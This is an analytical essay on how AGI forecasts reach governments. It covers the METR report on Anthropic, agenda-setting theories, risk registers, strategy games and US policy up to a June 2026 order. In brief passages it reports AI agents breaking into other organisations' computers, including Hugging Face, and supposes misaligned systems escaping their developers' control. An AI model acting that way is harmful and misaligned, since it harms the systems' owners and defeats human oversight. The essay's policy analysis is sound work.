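# Government attention to AGI timelines, and whether it helps or harms safety

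## What AGI timelines are, and what counts as government attention

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, from programming to running a research project. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general, so in US government documents it may refer to ordinary software. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and some timelines now put the date a year or two away. Such forecasts have reached heads of government, legislators and intelligence services, and people who worry about advanced AI disagree over whether that is good.

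Their disagreement involves three more terms. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A capable system that pursues something else could do great damage before anyone stops it. In a race dynamic, rival companies or states cut their safety work because each fears that the other will finish first. A worried government might fund alignment research and make developers slow down, but it might also enter the race.

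### A timeline is a probability distribution

People usually quote an AGI timeline as a single year. That year is normally the median of a probability distribution over possible arrival dates, which means the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then.

Two forecasts with the same median can support very different advice. For example, suppose that in December 2026 two forecasters both give a median of late 2034, eight years away. The first thinks AGI depends on a breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year. An eight-year median then implies a chance of about 8% a year, and a 1 − 2^(−3/8), or 23%, chance of arrival within three years. The second extrapolates a steady trend, and their forecast is a bell curve centred on eight years with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. Arrival within three years would be two standard deviations early, a chance of about 2%. A minister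 who asks both for a date will hear the same answer, even though the first forecaster thinks AGI is about ten times more likely to arrive within three years. The first also sees a one-in-four chance that AGI will take more than sixteen years, while the second puts that chance at less than one in a thousand.

AGI forecasts can be very wide. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A reader could fairly quote him as expecting AGI soon or in the mid-2030s. He also distinguishes between when AI could do those jobs and when it does even half of them, and gives a 50% chance that the gap exceeds ten years. A finance ministry worried about employment would care mostly about the second date, while a security service may care only about the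 first.

### The forecasts in December 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in early 2025, gives some of the earliest dates for AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised them on 10 November. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on geopolitical questions) in April and May, and their dates are towards the late end of the range. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"; Lee, 2026) sets out the institute's definition of AGI. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, falls in between. Its figures for early 2026 are second-hand, from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

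| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
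| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI that outdoes a top-tenth professional on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

The forecasts at each end of the table are conditional. The AI Futures forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's panel gave that a median chance of 80%, according to its summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Without that assumption, the median would be later.

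Some of the spread comes from definitions, and Metaculus offers a rough measure of how much because it asks about more than one milestone. In late July 2026, its forecasters put "weakly general AI" at August 2028 and the "first general AI system" at October 2032, so the choice of definition moved the date by about four years. But definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the panel. The AI Futures forecasters give roughly even odds that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, and such an AI would also meet the panel's definition, cost aside. The remaining gap of twenty-odd years reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, although some of it may be due to the panel answering half a year earlier.

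Forecasters like those on the panel have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders expected progress a little too soon, and what they predicted within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. These results are a reason to lean earlier than 2050, but eighteen months of progress is a weak guide to how much earlier when the question spans decades.

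Some forecasts name no milestone. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define the term. Lee objects that nobody will be able to grade this prediction, which is a problem because the report grades its own predictions (of its ten for the previous year, two came true, five partly and three not at all).

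Officials have the same problem. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought about 80 people from government, industry and research to the US Capitol, and its *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records three of the definitions they offered. One speaker described AGI as cognitive labour that a company can scale up at will, like millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another described "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war, and a third described a system able to speed up AI research itself. An economics department, an intelligence agency and a body that inspects AI laboratories could each take a different warning from that meeting and expect AGI at a different date.

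### METR's November report

The AI Futures Project's AGI forecasts have shifted considerably within a year. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the project's forecasters judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario, and moved their AGI estimate later, to between 2029 and 2032. In April the dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators, moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

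The cause was a report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. In the report, published on 5 November, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

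That last number is the one that changed people's forecasts. If AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, and they could not say with confidence why the old model had failed.

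The evidence is weaker than the reaction to it suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information and removed most of what METR thought most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. In an informal poll, employees said the newest model made them up to twelve times as productive, but METR called this very weak evidence. However, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, although it had changed its mind about obstacles several times during the work and had little confidence in this finding.

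OpenAI's figures from the same month show a similar trend at a lower level. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. It says humans remain central. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who already expected fast progress before METR reported, still puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. His estimate seems about right on this evidence. Arrival in 2027 is now plausible enough that a government would be foolish to ignore it, but the case for treating it as the most likely outcome rests heavily on one company's partly hidden data.

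### Four grades of attention

Government attention to advanced AI has four levels. The lowest is statements, such as speeches, hearings and summit communiqués. The second is staff and money. The third is public institutions that can test models and examine developers' internal evidence. The highest is binding rules, with penalties for companies that break them.

A government can talk much more about AGI without passing more binding laws, because talking is easier. A president who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe can say so in an afternoon. A law needs a majority, wording that a court can apply, and a regulator skilled enough to notice a breach. The three speakers in the Capitol showed that "AGI" is not wording a court can apply. A law's costs also fall immediately on a few rich companies with lobbyists, while its benefits are uncertain and shared by everybody, and it binds only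 domestic developers. A speech may even take the place of a law, since it gives a worried public a visible response.

The participants in the Capitol thought, roughly, that awareness was growing in the United States and money had gone into developing and adopting AI, but that there were no robust contingency plans for systems more capable than today's. They were an invited audience at a meeting held with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so their view isn't a neutral audit, but later reporting is consistent with it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, in its account of the METR report, that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. In the same article, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says policy makers struggle to gauge how fast progress is because most of the research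 happens inside the laboratories.

METR's position contrasts with the third grade. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, and agreed that they could publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This access is deep, but it belongs to a private nonprofit invited by the company it inspects, and nothing in the announcement obliges rivals to offer the same. OpenAI argues that the law should require laboratories to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement. Such a law would move one part of this voluntary disclosure into the fourth grade.

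### What belief in near AGI adds

Governments would promote AI even if nobody had ever heard of AGI, because they want productivity, tax revenue and better weapons. China's "AI Plus" strategy, as the Federation of American Scientists describes it, emphasizes spreading AI through existing industries, which a government could pursue without believing that superhuman AI is coming. It is therefore hard to infer much about the effect of AGI timelines from a rise in AI spending.

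The useful comparison is between a government that thinks AGI may be a few years off and the same government, with the same economic and military ambitions, that does not. The second government would probably still subsidise data centres. It would be very unlikely to plan for an AI system that escapes its developer's control, or to abandon safety tests because coming second seemed unbearable (the formal race model gives conditions under which that happens). Many measures, such as export controls on chips, are harder to classify. Incidents complicate the comparison further, because officials have a reason to act when AI agents break into computer systems, as some did in 2026, regardless of any forecast. There is a separate dispute over how officials should hear about AGI, and whether they should hear dates at all.

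People were debating whether to alert governments to AGI before the current forecasts appeared. On LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, one user commented on a post about international cooperation and an AI arms race that it might be better not to make the idea of such a race too widely known. Another user answered that a forum post was not a campaign to alert governments. The poster had asked in two private conversations whether to publish, and thought it unclear that telling governments would do harm, since they might curb unregulated private development, but wanted careful agreement before anybody tried. In another exchange there, one participant supposed that states would forbid private AGI projects as they forbid private sales of advanced weapons, and the reply was that this assumes governments recognise AGI as a threat.

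In 2021 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why governments did not seem to mind that companies were openly trying to build AGI, when a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal would get attention at once. Officials might have thought the claims were marketing, they might have been incompetent, or they might have expected AGI to come gradually and give no single firm a decisive lead. One commenter pointed out that governments were just as calm about companies that promised to colonise Mars, replace national currencies or deliver cheap fusion power, and suggested that officials saw AGI as another such promise. The user who asked the question thought the indifference might be temporary and could change quickly, particularly in the United States.

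## How forecasts and incidents reach government agendas

Officials ignore most of the problems that people bring to them. Ministers have limited time, and an unfamiliar danger competes for it with hospital waiting lists and the budget. Political scientists have studied since the 1970s why some issues get officials' attention, and three of their theories help explain how governments could ignore AGI for years and then take it up.

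### Three theories of agenda-setting

John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that flow through government more or less independently. The first is problems, which officials notice through statistics, crises and complaints about existing programmes. The second is proposals, which specialists refine for years, often before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, meaning elections, the public mood and the demands of organised interests. Policy changes when someone joins all three during a brief "policy window".

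An AGI timeline belongs to the problem stream. It may convince a minister that something is wrong without offering a policy to adopt. The AI Futures Project described the problem first, in the scenario *AI 2027*, and published its proposal more than a year later. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, with companies disclosing everything except the trained models. Its political prospects looked poor because Congress was gridlocked and the administration had only just come round to AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's creators, said it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. On Kingdon's theory this is reasonable, because a policy window may close before anyone can write a plan from scratch.

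Anthony Downs's essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades. At first only experts worry about the problem. Then some dramatic event alarms the public, who expect a quick solution. As they gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, they get discouraged or bored and lose interest, although agencies founded when interest is highest often survive. Downs thought the cycle was most likely where a problem hurts only a minority and comes from arrangements that benefit many others. AI fits the second condition well, since the models that frighten people also make money and save work. The first is a less natural fit because AGI hurts nobody before it arrives, so daily experience doesn't remind people of the problem. But new models come out every few months and may revive interest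 more often than pollution did.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. Officials and the public also learn of it at about the same time, which makes it hard for a government to handle it quietly. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event does more to change policy where an organised group is ready to use it. A forecast of AGI is not a focusing event, because nothing has happened yet. A break-in by AI agents, such as the one at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, comes much closer. People in AI policy call a focusing event caused by an AI system a "warning shot".

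### The channels

Company leaders have the most direct access. In April, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that the chief of staff would see Dario Amodei about Mythos, a new Anthropic model. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* describes a call between Vice President JD Vance and the heads of the largest AI companies, and reports that Vance was alarmed that models able to find software flaws by themselves could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. These executives know things about unreleased models that nobody in government knows, so their briefings are valuable and very hard to check. Because they are also selling the product, an official who hears from one of them that AGI is two years off can't easily tell whether the forecast is a warning or a sales pitch.

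Advisers and national security staff can repeat a forecast in meeting after meeting until it becomes part of how an administration thinks. The podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* features Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House. The host says that people from AI laboratories and former White House officials had been calling him for a couple of months to say that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term and that the country wasn't ready. The obvious weakness of this channel is that advisers leave with their president. Buchanan had already left the White House when he made his case in public, so he could no longer act on it as an adviser.

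Scenarios reach people who would never read a technical forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a story feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish it. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. In Interesting Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't name the paper, but Kokotajlo had been on the show the week before to discuss his forecast for 2027, so there is little doubt that Vance meant *AI 2027*.

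It is less clear what Vance took from *AI 2027*. He said that he was worried. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Some critics think this shows that the scenario failed. Much of its plot concerns a contest with a Chinese company, and they argue that readers outside the field will remember the contest and forget the safety warning. Its defenders reply that Washington had been talking about beating China for a decade before *AI 2027* appeared, and that it is already surprising for a vice president not to dismiss a pause outright. The defenders are right that the rivalry predates the scenario, but nothing in the interview suggests that reading it made Vance more favorable to a pause.

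A vivid date also becomes a liability when the forecast changes. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, responded angrily when one of the scenario's creators moved his forecast later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan felt deceived. Marcus isn't a neutral narrator, since he had harshly criticized the scenario when it came out. The forecasters had always given a range of dates, but officials remember the year in the title.

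Open letters work differently, because an official can read one in a minute. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, treat it as a prominent statement of the view that AI threatens humanity's existence. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. The letter may not have put it there, since ChatGPT had come out at the end of 2022 and by the spring ministers could try the technology for themselves. But the signatures probably helped make the subject respectable. The statement gave no date and proposed no law, so it did little for the other two of Kingdon's streams.

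Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Their reports describe what a model can do now, so officials don't have to trust anyone's prediction. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, compare such tests to tripwires. It is hard to decide which results should trigger a response. Developers publish different thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A minister may therefore receive an alarming result along with disagreement about whether to act on it.

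### How a risk assessment filters out AGI

A forecast that reaches an official still has to fit the procedures governments use to choose what to prepare for. Britain ranks threats in a National Security Risk Assessment, which is the basis for its public risk register. Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 a year.

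Suppose that in December 2026 an adviser reports a 10% chance that AGI will arrive in 2030. The forecast fails the first rule because the two-year window ends in December 2028, and it would still fail if the chance were 90%. No part of 2030 falls within the window until January 2028. Officials who follow the rule therefore get at most two years' notice of AGI, whenever it arrives.

The likelihood rule gives the opposite result. A 10% chance of AGI arriving in 2030 is ten thousand times the rule's floor of one in 100,000. The assessment covers disasters, and AGI might arrive without one. But even if only one arrival in a thousand led to catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe from AGI arriving in 2030 would be 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000, which is still ten times the floor. An official who sets AGI aside as too unlikely would need far more confidence than any forecast in the table above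 could justify.

The time limit is most harmful when officials ask for a single date. The two forecasters in the earlier example both gave a median of late 2034, far outside the two-year window. But the one who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely every year puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2028 at about 16%. The one who extrapolates a trend puts it just under 1%, or roughly 0.4% a year, which is still about 400 times the floor. An official who asked for the whole distribution would see that both forecasts imply a reportable risk within the two years.

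AI would then face a third obstacle because the British register treats it as a "chronic" risk, a slow pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than as an acute emergency. Mengesha and colleagues rely partly on sources from 2018 and 2021 for the rules, so the details may have changed. A risk forecast for 2030 would fall within a five-year window. Inclusion in the register doesn't guarantee good preparation either. Pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19.

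In Washington, the process for deciding which warnings to act on is less formal and depends more on which officials are involved. *Vance warns AI shouldn’t outrank humans in war* reports that after Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted closer oversight of powerful models, while David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, campaigned for lighter oversight. Officials drafted an executive order in response to the cyber threat, but it lacked political support, and Trump decided at the last minute not to sign it.

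### Evidence from strategy games that attention fades

Some of the evidence that governments lose interest comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that three of its authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

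Players form four teams, two representing states (usually the United States and China) and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team decides how to divide its AI research and chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen and can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. If a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll that takes earlier safety work into account usually decides whether the AI is safe.

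When players took strong action on AI safety early, they sometimes turned their attention and actions to other goals in later turns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that real governments could also grow complacent after acting firmly, cut the budget, and return to the subject only after a warning shot. This closely resembles Downs's cycle, but the mechanism may be simpler. Teams get only two actions a turn, so a team that has just passed a safety law has good reason to spend the next turn on Taiwan or the economy, and ministers are similarly limited in how much they can do at once.

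The paper reports only that attention sometimes faded, and doesn't count the games in which it did. Its evidence is what the three facilitators remembered, helped by written records that covered 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators had also designed the game, resolved the players' moves and discussed their experiences with each other for years, so their accounts are not independent. Some of the results follow from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments in the game fall behind.

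The players were not ministers either. Of the 38 games that an existing group arranged, university courses and think tanks or charities accounted for seven each, student groups for six and AI companies for four. The list has no category for governments. The other five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. Such players might stay focused on safety longer than a real cabinet would, which makes their drift more striking. But a player risks nothing by changing the subject, while a real law comes with staff, a budget and people who will complain if it lapses. The games are good evidence that attention can fade even among people who care about AI safety, but they can't show how often or how quickly it would fade in a real government.

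### What survey experiments have tested

Critics of extinction warnings worry instead that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about one danger makes people care less about the other.

They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact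 would be. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines, in points on the scale shown.

| What people rated | First study: 3,000 in the US | Second study: 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Third study: 4,800 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (1–5) | | +0.25 (1–5); +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (1–5) | | +0.12 (1–5); +0.14 (1–10) |
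| Impact of immediate harms | | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |

Three of these effects remain significant after correction for the large number of tests: the increases of 0.28 and 0.25 in the first row, and the 0.18 below them. So the warnings made people somewhat more worried about extinction, by about 7% of the scale's range in the first study, and if anything slightly more worried about present harms. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the critics, but it narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not appear in the larger third study. That study recruited only Americans, so the warnings could still have this effect on British readers alone. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

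Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction risk from AI doesn't crowd out people's concern about its immediate harms, at least straight afterwards. Their participants were members of the public, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research. The finding may not apply to ministries, because people can become more worried about every risk at once, but a civil servant who spends a week on extinction can't spend that week on biased hiring software.

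The experiments also leave the question about timelines open, because Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger and did not compare an early arrival date with a late one. In their second study, they asked about support for AI regulation, but the article reports effects only on beliefs about AI's risks, which can shift without changing what a person wants the government to do.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more pessimistic about extinction warnings. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and can't picture themselves in a story about the end of humanity. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Most of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on campaigns, and they aim to mobilise the public rather than to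 persuade ministers. Their advice is at least consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's study, whose participants gave immediate harms higher ratings.

There is less research on officials. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023. Comparing the two years can show that opinions changed, but not whether a warning changed them, because much else happened in between, including the spread of ChatGPT. Local officials also have little say over companies that train frontier models. A national security adviser, who reads classified reports and has to think about China, might respond to a short timeline differently from local officials.

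### Forecasts and incidents as triggers

Vance's responses to a forecast and to an existing AI model allow a rough comparison. In May 2025, he had read a detailed forecast of catastrophe and expressed worry and uncertainty. After hearing about Mythos, a model that could already find software flaws, he was on a call with chief executives, naming the kinds of places that might be hit and telling them that everyone needed to work together. The model doesn't explain the whole difference, because the call came later, when AI had become a bigger subject generally, and Washington already has agencies to deal with cyberattacks. The forecast may also have prepared him to take the news seriously. Still, a flaw in a hospital's software gives officials an immediate task, which a probabilistic forecast about 2030 does not.

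The Mythos case had elements of both a forecast and an incident. The model's capability was real, but Vance was reacting to what it might do to a water plant, before any plant had failed. This may be the best early notice a government can hope for, because it gets attention before anyone is hurt. However, it depends on a developer or an institute telling the government what it has found.

After an incident, governments tend to prepare for another of the same kind. In the mid-2000s, US planners drew up 15 national scenarios to work out which emergency capabilities the country needed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 concerned terrorism. A government shaken by an AI cyberattack might likewise spend heavily on network security and learn little about misaligned systems, even if misalignment had caused the attack. An incident may also come too late. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue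 that states that wait for a warning shot may find it difficult to govern advanced AI well afterwards.

Forecasts probably have the most effect when an incident occurs that they can help explain. Suppose AI agents break into a company's servers during a test. An official who has never heard of misalignment will treat it as a computer crime and refer it to the police or the cyber agency. One who has read a scenario in which AI systems escape their developers' control may ask why the agents did it, and what a more capable model would do in the same position. This official is also more likely to know someone who has a proposal ready. But they may equally remember the part of the scenario in which China wins, and conclude that the answer is to build the more capable model before China does.

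## How attention to AGI rose, fell and returned in Washington

US officials considered AGI as early as 2016 and decided it could wait. In 2023 they required developers to report on their most powerful models, and in 2025 they dropped the requirement. They returned to the subject in 2026, after an AI model alarmed them and AI agents broke into other companies' computers.

### From 2016 to 2024

In October 2016 a committee of President Obama's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Interest in AI had grown that spring, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The committee agreed with most industry experts that "General AI" was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy.

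Besides pointing to the long timeline, the committee argued that the best way to prepare for a distant danger was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, so a government that feared superintelligence would do much the same as one that didn't. This argument is good only if there are decades, rather than a few years, in which to learn from smaller problems. The committee did ask agencies to watch for milestones on the way to AGI and companies to say when they expected to reach them, but the companies didn't have to answer. That autumn, Obama told *Wired* that his national security team should, for now, worry more about hostile actors breaking into computer systems than about machines taking over the world.

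ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. The journalists O'Brien and Miller reported that in July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for security, partly with independent experts, and publish flaws and risks. In October President Biden signed an executive order that went further. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed a demand under the act risked a fine or up to a year in prison. No known model had used that much computing power, so officials wrote the rule for systems they expected later. The Commerce Department also founded an AI Safety Institute.

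The order therefore reached the two highest grades of attention, institutions with access to models and binding rules, although the rules were narrow. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, calls the order a light-touch approach that relied heavily on voluntary commitments and disappointed many experts. Officials were responding to what they had seen the new models do and to scientists' warnings about the next ones, not to an AI accident. The Associated Press reported at the time that Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, and that a senior aide thought it had given him more to worry about.

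*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee that humans might lose control of an AI system "in as little as a few years". Representative Don Beyer said that Congress couldn't ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction, because one-in-a-thousand events happen. In 2024 a bipartisan working group of four senators, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, noted that AGI had no agreed definition. The group encouraged the relevant committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop a policy. This order is reasonable, but it delayed policy until those questions were answered, and experts still dispute the answers in December 2026.

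Four other senators proposed a framework that year for AI that could help someone build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Their framework didn't require a definition of AGI. Congress enacted neither group's ideas on extreme risks. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged such risks and didn't try to measure how common those statements were. Their collection therefore shows that some legislators took AGI seriously, but not that Congress as a whole did.

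### Security and competition replace safety

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous summer on the grounds that the order hindered innovation, so the reason was an election pledge rather than any new evidence about AI. Three days later he signed another order, printed in the U.S. Code, that told officials to review every policy and regulation that had followed from Biden's. The purpose, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025), was to reverse "harmful Biden Administration AI policies" and strengthen American dominance in AI. (The Genesis Mission itself is a programme to speed up science with AI.)

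The vocabulary changed too. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But its testing work survived, and in July the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre the job of evaluating frontier models for risks to national security. This fits Downs's observation that agencies founded at the height of public interest often outlast it. However, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the plan as an achievement in removing "onerous regulations", then lists a December 2025 order against the burden of differing state laws.

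Meanwhile, forecasts were getting shorter. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, said in his March 2025 podcast interview that he disliked the term AGI but expected systems that would fit it within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He also thought it vital for national security that the United States lead. Four months earlier, a congressional commission on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. Neither Buchanan nor the commission belonged to the new administration, but both saw a short timeline as a reason to compete, so belief in near AGI would not by itself have brought "safety" back.

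Trump's own advisers were more sceptical. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. The White House was aware of AGI timelines by then, but Sacks mainly treated them as failed predictions.

Congress took AGI more seriously. In the annual defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, it told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its members are to study how and when AGI might arrive and how far rivals have progressed, and to work out how the department should adopt such systems while keeping humans able to override them. They must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. This is the clearest case in the US record of a forecast leading to action without an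 incident to prompt it. The duty falls on the Pentagon, not on companies, so it belongs to the second grade, staff and money. It also passed as part of a bill that Congress approves every year, and a separate bill on AGI would have been much less likely to pass.

### Mythos and the June order

Mythos, the Anthropic model that could find software flaws by itself, prompted government action where the forecasts had not. Officials drafted an executive order in response, but Trump refused at the last minute to sign it. On 2 June 2026 he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409. It asks companies to show their models to the government before release, which they were already free to do. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that officials had cut the period for this voluntary review from 90 days to 30. They also added a sentence ruling out "any mandatory governmental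 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*.

The rest of the order is mostly about defending against hackers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to run a clearinghouse where companies can voluntarily share information about software flaws and help fix them. The order gave officials responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritize defending them (Federal Register, 2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by attributing American leadership in AI partly to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

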